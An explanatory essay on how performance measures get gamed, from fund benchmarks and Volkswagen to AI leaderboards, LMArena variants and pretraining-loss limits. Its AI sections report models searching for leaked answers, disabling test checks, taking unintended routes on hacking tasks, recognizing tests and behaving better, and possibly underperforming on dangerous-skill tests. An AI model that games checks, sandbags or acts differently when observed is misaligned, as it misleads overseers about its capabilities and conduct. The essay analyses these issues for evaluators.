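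The EU lowered the assumed share in 2025 and planned to lower it again on November 29, 2026. The German institutes estimated that the gap for the cars they studied, more than 300% under the original rule, would have been about 100% under the 2025 rule and 40% under the next one. Jutarnji list's *Europska unija objavila važnu promjenu oko plug-in hibrida* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed the date in June. One day before the change was due, the Commission proposed delaying it until January 2030, Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. A higher assumed share gives carmakers better ratings without any change to their cars, and their trade association had lobbied to cancel the reduction.

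### Practice questions and leaked answers

AI developers usually know the test conditions at least as well as carmakers did. Many benchmarks are public, often with the answers. A developer can write thousands of practice problems in the style of a programming benchmark and train its model on them. If this makes the model better at programming in general, the higher score reflects a real improvement. But the model may mainly learn patterns specific to the benchmark, for example that the bug is nearly always in a single file. The higher score then overstates the improvement, and even the developer may not know by how much.

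A model can also memorize the test. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, including pages where people have posted benchmark questions and answers. Suppose a model can really solve 60% of a benchmark's questions but has memorized the answers to a tenth of them. It gets all of those right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 64%. In general, if a share *c* of the questions has leaked and the model's true score is *p*, the leak adds

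*c × (1 − p)*.

The same leak would add 7 points to a model with a true score of 30%, but only 1 point to a model at 90%. Leaks therefore make weak models look closer to strong ones. Developers can search their training data for exact copies of test questions and delete them, but they may miss translated or reworded copies, so a leak can raise a score without anyone intending it.

Models that can search the web can also find the answers during the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a 2025 experiment in which the testing firm Scale AI caught models looking up answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. According to CAISI, performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked the site. Scale AI measured that drop on the questions whose answers the models had found, which were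 only about 3% of the total, so the effect on the overall score would have been less than one point.

### Loopholes in the scoring

CAISI also used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests for shortcuts, and staff then checked the tool's findings. Hamin and Edelman reported the results in November 2025. They distinguish between two kinds of shortcut: finding a leaked solution and exploiting a flaw in the automatic scoring. The table shows how often each led to a success.

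| Benchmark | Task | Shortcut | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve hacking exercises | Searching the web for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs in real software | Looking up newer versions of the software | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs in real software | Disabling checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Attack a server through a given security flaw | Crashing the server by some other means | 4.8% |

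These are minimum figures, since the search may have missed some cases. The first three are too small to matter much, but 4.8% could change a close ranking. Suppose one model exploits the given flaw in 30% of its runs and crashes the server by other means in another 4.8%. It would score 34.8%, higher than a model that does the task properly in 33% of its runs. The 4.8% is the rate across all the runs that CAISI searched, so the inflation could be worse for a model that took the shortcut more often than others.

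The instructions were partly to blame. CAISI hadn't told the models that they must use the specified flaw to attack the server, so crashing it another way broke no explicit rule. Hamin and Edelman still call this cheating, because they judge by whether the result measures what the tester meant to measure. That definition is sensible for someone reading a score, but under it a report of "cheating" isn't evidence that the developer or the model did anything dishonest.

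Developers can cause the problem unintentionally. They train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a computer often decides whether a task is complete. If disabling a check earns the same reward as fixing the bug, the model may learn to disable checks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured this tendency with versions of common benchmarks that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Part of a new model's lead over an old one may therefore come from being better at finding loopholes.

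Testers may also disagree about what counts as a loophole. When CAISI examined its records, it realized that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from other testers' published records, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Two correct SWE-bench Verified scores could therefore come from tests run under different conditions.

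### The special version of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Its launch announcement, which Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, advertised the model's low cost for its performance and, in the same sentence, an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version".

LMArena is a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. A model with a lead of *d* points should win a share of

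*1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

of its votes against the other model, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. With 1417 points, Maverick ranked second. It was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

Outside testers soon noticed that the model on LMArena differed from the one they could download. Meta had tuned the LMArena version for conversation and had privately tested other variants on the site. Birchtree's blog post *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* compares LMArena to the Pepsi Challenge, in which people took one sip of each cola and tended to choose the sweeter one. A chatty answer may win a quick vote in the same way, even if people would tire of the style after a week.

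LMArena then tested the version Meta had released. That version ranked behind several older models, including GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*. It ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Formatting doesn't seem to explain most of the difference. LMArena has a setting meant to separate an answer's content from its presentation. With it on, the experimental version dropped only from second to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Either the two versions also differed in substance, or voters liked something about the experimental version's manner that the setting didn't account for.

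Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, and 1417 was its correct score, so the company was gaming the ranking without misreporting the result. But the disclosure was of little use to customers, who couldn't download that version and had no score for the one they could download. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. LMArena then updated its policies and decided to rank only the unmodified Maverick from then on.

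Some people made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained its models on the benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied it. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*.

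LeCun's remark doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, since a company can pick the best model for each benchmark without training any of them on the questions. But it suggests that the problem went beyond LMArena. LeCun was well placed to hear what had happened, but he wasn't a direct witness. He had said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was also leaving Meta after disagreements about its direction.

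The special version did Meta little good. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group. But outsiders could detect the switch partly because they could download the released model and compare it with the tested version. If a developer offered its model only through its own website and changed it after the test, customers would find the change much harder to prove.

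### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's ordinary diesel cars had software that detected when they were being tested in a laboratory. It monitored signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

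Researchers discovered the excess by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. US regulators accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratory readings were accurate, but the cars rarely behaved that way outside a laboratory.

### Models that recognize a test

Recent AI models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, often better. A test can be easy to spot if it involves a company with an invented name, a convenient file of incriminating emails and an obvious temptation to do something wrong. A model's training data also includes many descriptions of AI tests, and its developer may have trained it on similar exercises.

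Volkswagen engineers wrote software to detect the emissions test, but an AI model may learn to detect tests without its developer intending it. If a developer rewards a model for behaving well in artificial scenarios, the model may learn to behave well in general or only when a situation looks artificial, since both earn the same reward. In the second case, the developer can publish the test result in good faith and still mislead readers.

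Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of the tests it recognizes and 4% of those it doesn't. If it recognizes a share *r* of the tests, the reported rate is

*r × 0.5% + (1 − r) × 4%*.

A model that recognizes half the tests gets a reported rate of 2.25%. If its successor recognizes 90% of them and the other two numbers stay the same, the rate falls to 0.85%. Reported misbehavior would drop by more than 60%, but people using the two models for ordinary work might notice no difference.

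Tests of ability can also be distorted when a model recognizes them. If a model does worse on purpose when it suspects a test of dangerous skills, the developer will report that it is less capable than it is. A model could also look worse behaved in a test than it is in real use, if it misbehaves only because it has worked out that the scenario isn't real.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search it for signs that a model has recognized a test. They can report how often a model writes that the situation seems to be a test, and whether it behaves differently when it does. But a model can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them, so a low count doesn't show that recognition is rare. Investigators in the Volkswagen case could examine the software and find the part that switched the pollution controls, but in an AI model the equivalent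 may be spread across billions of numbers that no one wrote by hand.

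## Choosing which tests and results to report

A firm that can't get a good result on one test can sometimes report the result of a different test. It can do this even when a field is compulsory, if it can choose which test or comparison to report there. For example, US investment funds must show their returns next to those of a market index, but until recently managers could choose almost any index.

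### Funds that choose an easy index

Suppose a fund buys shares in small companies and earns 9% in a year when an index of large companies rises 7% and an index of small companies rises 10%. The fund beats the large-company index by 2 percentage points and trails the small-company index by 1. A manager who names the large-company index in the prospectus can advertise the lead using only correct figures.

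Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, found that almost a third of actively managed, diversified US share funds named a benchmark index that didn't match their style. A fund's style is the size of the companies it buys and whether it prefers cheap shares or fast-growing companies. Funds that beat their named index attracted more money, even after Sensoy accounted for better-suited measures of their performance.

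Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley (2021), in *Benchmark Discrepancies and Mutual Fund Performance Evaluation*, found that mismatched indexes were on average easier to beat than the right ones. Funds with a mismatch tended to be riskier than the index they named, and on average they beat that index but fell behind the one that best fitted their holdings. According to *Credit Where It's Not Due*, active bond funds also beat their declared indexes, by 3% over three years, and the choice of index explained the whole lead.

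The best evidence that managers do this deliberately comes from funds that changed their index. When a fund names a new index, it also replaces the past returns that readers compare with its own. *Moving the Goalposts?* (2025) examined these changes, collected by hand from prospectuses, and found that funds tended to add indexes with low past returns and drop indexes with high ones. Funds with high fees, poor performance or departing customers were more likely to do this. They attracted new money afterwards, although they continued to do worse than similar funds. If managers had only been correcting mistakes, they should have switched to harder indexes about as often as to easier ones.

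In *Self-Declared benchmarks and fund manager intent*, Chen, Evans and Sun (2025) found that the share of fund assets held by funds with a mismatched index fell from 45% in 2008 to 27% in 2020, mainly because specialized funds switched to indexes that fitted them. They credit market forces, including competition and better-informed investors. They also found that a mismatch was less likely to make a fund look better if its strategy was hard to categorize, so some managers may have had no good index to choose.

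Regulators have narrowed the choice. Since July 2024, shareholder reports have had to compare a fund with an index of the overall market. An index of growth, value or small-company shares doesn't qualify, according to the SEC's *Tailored Shareholder Reports Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the funds' trade body, objects that a comparison with the whole market shows little about how well a manager picked energy stocks. ICI's *What the Tailored Shareholder Report Rules Get Right* describes a survey in which more than 90% of fund groups had added a broad index and kept their old one, so their readers now see an index the manager picked alongside one the manager had little choice over.

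### Funds that open to the public after a good run

A fund company can also choose which of its funds the public sees. In a practice the industry calls incubation, it starts several small funds with its own money, waits a few years, then opens the successful ones to investors and closes the rest. An article from the Darden School of Business describes a company that started about a dozen such funds. One of them returned 30%, and investors put more than $2 billion into it, but its overall performance after it opened was mediocre.

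Luck alone can produce a fund like that. If no manager has any skill, each fund has a one-in-ten chance of finishing in the top tenth of the market. The chance that at least one of 12 independent funds does so is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. The company can then advertise that fund's record, which is accurate but does not predict how the fund will do next.

*Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) measured the effect using funds from 1996 to 2005, when companies incubated almost a quarter of new funds. During incubation, the incubated funds beat others by 3.5% after adjusting for risk. They attracted more money when they opened, but their performance advantage then disappeared. Better managers would have kept at least part of the lead, so most of it probably came from luck or the easier conditions of running a small private fund.

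Companies didn't always pick the funds that had shown the most skill. *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009) found that funds with higher total returns were more likely to open to the public, but that risk-adjusted returns made no difference. A fund could therefore open because its manager had taken large risks in a good year. *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?* (Shirley and Stark, 2016) found that many of the funds that opened had done worse than others during incubation. These tended to be in categories that attract a lot of money, so a company could earn fees from them without a good record.

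### Which benchmarks AI developers advertise

AI developers have more freedom than fund managers, because no rule makes them report a particular benchmark. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even the most popular benchmark, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements they analyzed.

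This variety lets developers choose flattering results. Suppose two equally good models are run on the same 20 tests and each scores higher on ten. If each developer advertises only the ten tests its model won, customers will see each model presented as the better one.

Developers also choose what to call a result, and sometimes they write the test themselves. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it called it a coding test. Others listed it under headings such as "reasoning", and xAI once put it under "cost-efficient intelligence". Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models, ten of them from OpenAI. A developer may write a test because nobody else has a good one for a new skill, but writing it also lets the developer pick tasks that its models already do well.

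Unreliable answers don't seem to stop developers from using a test. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reviewed chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a popular expert-level test. It estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of them. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the test came after that review.

The percentages for single developers and single releases make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. A benchmark that only one developer uses can still help a customer if the announcement includes rivals' scores on it, and the percentages don't measure how often that happens. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, which often contain more results. For example, none of the 231 benchmarks tested safety, but developers usually report safety tests in their model cards.

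Developers also have innocent reasons for reporting different benchmarks. Benchmarks become less informative as models improve. GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, which leaves later models almost no room to do better, so continuing to report MATH would show customers very little. About 72% of the benchmarks in the announcements were less than three years old. The 139 models also differ in what they do. Some produce images, sound or video, and a speech recognition test would be irrelevant to an image generator.

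To tell these reasons apart from gaming, we would need to know which results developers left out. Researchers could find the omitted results for funds because anyone can compare a fund's returns with any index. But an AI developer's unreported scores may exist only inside the company. Outsiders can run the missing tests on a released model, but this costs money, and they can't know which tests the developer tried first. A developer that dropped a benchmark whenever its new model fell behind its rivals would look much like the funds in *Moving the Goalposts?* Baack and colleagues' data cover only one year, which is too short to show such a pattern clearly.

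At least one recent announcement included results unfavorable to the company's own model. When xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, it published a table comparing four models on ten benchmarks, and competitors had the best score on seven. For rival companies' models, xAI used the best scores it could find, including those the companies had reported themselves, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's blog post *The table was honest* (2026). xAI still chose the ten benchmarks, but a company that only wanted to flatter its model would have chosen others.

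### Testing 27 versions in private

Incubation has a close equivalent on LMArena, the website that ranks models by users' votes. The site published results only for publicly available models, so a developer could test many variants, release the best and leave the other scores unpublished. Meta tried other versions there besides its special version of Llama 4. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 of the site's matchups between January and March 2025 and worked out which developers had made the unnamed models. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google, plus another 16 from Meta on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

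Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the site. They disclosed this, and the statistical problem they describe doesn't depend on who noticed it.

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Their scores will still differ, because different people vote on them. The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from its true level by chance. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of *n* scores will on average exceed the true level by

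*m(n) × standard error*,

where *m(n)* is the average highest value among *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. For 27 draws, *m* is about 2.0. On LMArena's scale, the standard error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, if the opponents are evenly matched. That gives about 11 points for 1,000 votes and about 6 for 3,000.

| Equally good variants | *m(n)* | Average excess with 1,000 votes each | Average excess with 3,000 votes each |
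|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

A model 22 points ahead of another wins only about 53% of the votes between them, but a small lead can be worth several places on a crowded leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

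LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer allowed to keep the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from such noise.

LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had reported that testing ten variants could raise the best score by about 100 points, but that number came from a simulation in which they chose how much the variants' scores varied. A 100-point gain from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, roughly six times the standard error for 1,000 votes. Elsewhere, they put the gain from 20 variants at about 50 points, which implies a much smaller spread. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000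 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

LMArena also argued that the excess fades as new people vote. If a model's score is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, and the site adds 3,000 fresh votes, the excess drops to about 6.5 points. But developers advertise a score at launch, when the excess is largest. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at the same time, it would label the score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, so a developer that tested ten would avoid the label.

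Fresh votes remove only the part of the lead that comes from luck. Real variants also differ in how much voters like them. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 11. The best of 27 will then score about 37 points above the average variant, with about 24 of those points real and 13 due to luck. LMArena considers the real part a good thing, because the site has helped the developer find its best model. This defense is fair if the developer releases that model and customers want the same things as voters. In the case of Llama 4, Meta released a different version.

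Private testing also lets developers collect the questions that voters ask and train on them. Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of data from the site. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so we can't assume the same gain on the live site. The experiment still shows that training on this data can improve a model a lot on one kind of test while helping little on other tasks.

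The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic groups and concluded that only some developers knew they could test privately. LMArena said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if the site had capacity. Even if every developer had known, a developer with 27 variants to test would have gained more than a developer with a single model.

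### One answer or the most common of 64

After choosing a test, a developer still has to choose the settings. xAI's launch of Grok 3 in February 2025 led to a public argument about that choice. The company's chart showed scores on AIME 2025 for two versions of the model. The highest score came from a method in which the model answers each question 64 times and the tester counts only its most common answer. The table uses figures from Data Phoenix (2025).

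| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini-high | 86.6 | not on xAI's chart |

OpenAI's model beats both versions of Grok when each gets one attempt, and falls behind only when its single attempt is compared with their 64 attempts. An OpenAI employee pointed out the missing score, while xAI co-founder Igor Babushkin insisted the company had done nothing wrong, according to ChainCatcher's *OpenAI employees publicly accused xAI's latest AI model Grok3* (2025).

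Taking a model's most common answer over many attempts can raise its score a lot without any change to the model. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. With 64 independent attempts, the right answer will be the most common about 95% of the time. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, that figure falls to about 5%. The method therefore helps a model that is usually right but unreliable, but it lowers the score of one that usually makes the same mistake.

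The 93.3 is a real result but a poor basis for comparison with a rival that had one attempt. This kind of choice doesn't show up in Baack and colleagues' dataset because they counted different ways of scoring the same test as one benchmark.

### When outsiders run the same test

A second party's result would help readers notice a flattering choice of settings, but 98.2% of the pairings in the audit by Reuel and colleagues had results from only one party. That party wasn't always the developer, because many of the results came from public leaderboards. The figure therefore measures how rarely anyone checks a result, whoever published it first.

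The audit found 181 groups of results in which several organizations reported the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all the pairings on which more than one party had reported. The lower figure probably includes many pairings that lack two scores for the same metric and so can't be compared.

The 51.9% is still hard to interpret. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, and AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so two extra correct answers raise a score by 6.7 points. There are also few groups, and they are unlikely to be typical, since outsiders tend to test famous models and results they doubt. The audit covers only published results that its software could collect, with more from English-language tests and leading models than from others. It omits tests that a developer ran and kept private.

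Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than the company had reported. Reiter (2025) explains that OpenAI had changed the test's set-up, perhaps justifiably, but that the change made comparisons with other systems meaningless, and calls this gaming. A company may have good reasons to use the set-up that suits its model, but a ranking then partly measures the set-up.

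The other dispute concerned FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that when the research group Epoch AI tested o3 after its release in April 2025, the model did worse than OpenAI had originally stated. OpenAI had announced its score four months earlier, based on tests of an earlier version of the model with more computing power. The score could have been correct for that version, which customers couldn't buy.

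### Looking strong and looking weak

Developers usually want high scores, but a low score can be more convenient on a test of dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A high score may commit the developer to stronger safeguards or delay a release.

A model's test score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to show its full ability. They can improve the instructions, provide tools, allow more attempts or train the model further on similar tasks. More elicitation usually raises the score, so a developer has a reason to do a lot of it when it wants the model to look capable and little when it wants the model to look safe.

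Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 5% of attempts without special tools and 15% with them. If the attempts are independent, the developer can choose among four correct figures:

| | One attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 5% | 40% |
| With tools | 15% | 80% |

If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50%, only one of the four settings would trigger them. An advertisement for a security product might use the 80% figure for the same model.

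A developer could also test the model with its safeguards on. If the model refuses half the tasks, its score will fall even though it still has the skill. The lower score helps estimate what ordinary users can do, but it understates the danger from someone who steals the model or gets around its refusals.

On a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer that wants its model to look safe would report the lowest of many scores rather than the highest. Suppose it gives 27 equally capable variants a test of 100 dangerous tasks, and each variant has a true success rate of 20%. The standard error of each score is 4 points, so the lowest score will be about 12% on average. Reporting only that score would make the model look much safer than it is.

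Developers also have reasons to avoid a low score. Companies that want to fix security flaws value a model that is good at finding them, and a reputation for building powerful models can attract customers and investors. A developer that reports little danger also risks embarrassment, or worse, if someone later uses the model in a serious attack. No public study appears to have measured how often developers hold back on elicitation.

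One warning sign is a difference in test settings within a single model's documents. A developer that used tools and many attempts for the model's coding score, but a single attempt without tools for its hacking score, should explain why. The reason may be innocent, since tests of dangerous skills can be expensive and may need scarce experts. But a low score doesn't show that a model lacks a skill in the way a high score shows that it has one, because the testers may not have tried very hard.

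## A proposed common score for AI capability and how it could be gamed

A developer that wants its model to look weak can test it half-heartedly, so a limit based on test scores would reward poor testing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as a common figure that is harder to game this way. It measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. He published the figure for OpenAI's models and argued that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

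Pachocki also suggested "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity is loss expressed on another scale. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading models' written reasoning. He didn't set a limit or name anyone to enforce it. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI gets, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

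### How the loss works and what OpenAI published

A language model reads text as tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average over all *n* tokens in the test text:

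*loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n*.

Suppose a model gave the correct token a probability of 80%, then 50%, then 10%. The three terms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.07. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.9, so the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among three equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of data from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI testing organization METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022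 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. At the recent pace, a developer would reduce the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace.

### Why loss is attractive

Benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly every question right, as GPT-5 did on MATH. Loss has kept falling through several generations of models, and Pachocki argues that it has remained a reliable measure of raw capability. He reasons that the various methods of building AI mostly use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Working out what a program does, for example, helps a model predict the program's next line.

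Measuring loss also avoids several of the choices that make benchmark scores hard to compare. The tester doesn't have to write a prompt, supply tools, decide how many attempts to allow or judge whether an answer is good enough. The main things left to agree on are the text and the unit.

The obvious alternative is computing power, which laws already use, but it can mislead because, unlike loss, it doesn't reflect improvements in training methods. Anthropic recently disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Anthropic counts operations as California's SB 53 does, those models fall below the act's threshold. This doesn't look like bunching, since a company aiming to stay just under the threshold would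 have little reason to stop so far short of it.

Loss doesn't correspond to any particular skill, which is its weakness as a common score. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A government can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Pachocki acknowledged this problem and three others: companies are hard to compare, loss leaves out progress made outside pretraining, and the lowest loss a model could reach is unknown.

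### Longer and shorter tokens

The usual unit is loss per token, but developers cut text into tokens differently. GPT-3 has about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. As with serving sizes on food, the number of units affects the figure. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
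| Tokens in the text | 250 | 300 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Total loss | 225 | 234 |
| Loss per byte | 0.225 | 0.234 |

Model B has the lower average loss per token, even though it predicts the text worse, because its tokens are shorter and short tokens are easier to guess. The second half of a long word, for example, is often nearly certain once the first half is known. The tester corrects for this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on how either model splits it into tokens.

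David Manheim raised the problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), on the day Pachocki published his proposal. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. In the example, a limit of 0.80 per token would stop model B's developer and let model A's continue, although A is the better predictor.

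Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens wasn't hard. They were right that the adjustment is easy. Manheim answered that a company trying in good faith to write a common rule shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting. That is a reasonable complaint about how OpenAI treated its rivals, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI chose the unit to favor itself, because loss per token is the field's usual unit.

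The same problem might affect OpenAI's own history, though nobody has shown that it does. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for the new set of tokens OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new set cut the test data into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted exactly as well as GPT-4 would report a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. At the slow pace of 2022 to 2025, that difference would hide about two years of progress.

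A limit would also give a developer approaching it a reason to make its model's loss look high, the opposite of what it wants when advertising. It could do this by using longer tokens. If model A cut the same text into 200 tokens and its total loss stayed at 225, its loss per token would be 1.125 instead of 0.90. At the recent pace of progress, making the loss look even 0.03 higher would give the developer about ten more weeks before it reached the limit.

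Loss per byte would remove this opportunity, but only if every developer used the same test text. OpenAI used its own code and Anthropic used its own data, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase argues that this is fine at first, because the change in loss within one company's models matters most. A limit that applies to several companies needs losses that can be compared between them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could easily put together a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026, written for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group).

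The kind of text might matter too. The researcher Toby Ord worried that OpenAI's use of code distorts the trend, because developers now train their models on more of it. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a study of models with downloadable weights, gives some reassurance. Ivanov measured loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used.

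### Training that the loss leaves out

Pretraining is only the first stage of building a model. In the second, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing working code. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

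The first is that loss doesn't measure anything the model learns in the second stage. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The figures below come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
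| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but their scores were 22 points apart. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to show the least a model can do, but not the most.

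When OpenAI built o3, there was no limit to game, and it had good commercial reasons to improve the model. Under a limit, a developer could put its effort into the second stage without changing its reported loss, much as a fund manager can move research costs out of the expense ratio.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and outsiders can't check a score on an internal index. But Pachocki had already acknowledged the omission, and Ivanov found the same effect using public scores. He used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to fit an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date. He adjusted the loss for differences in how the models split text into tokens. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as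 fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

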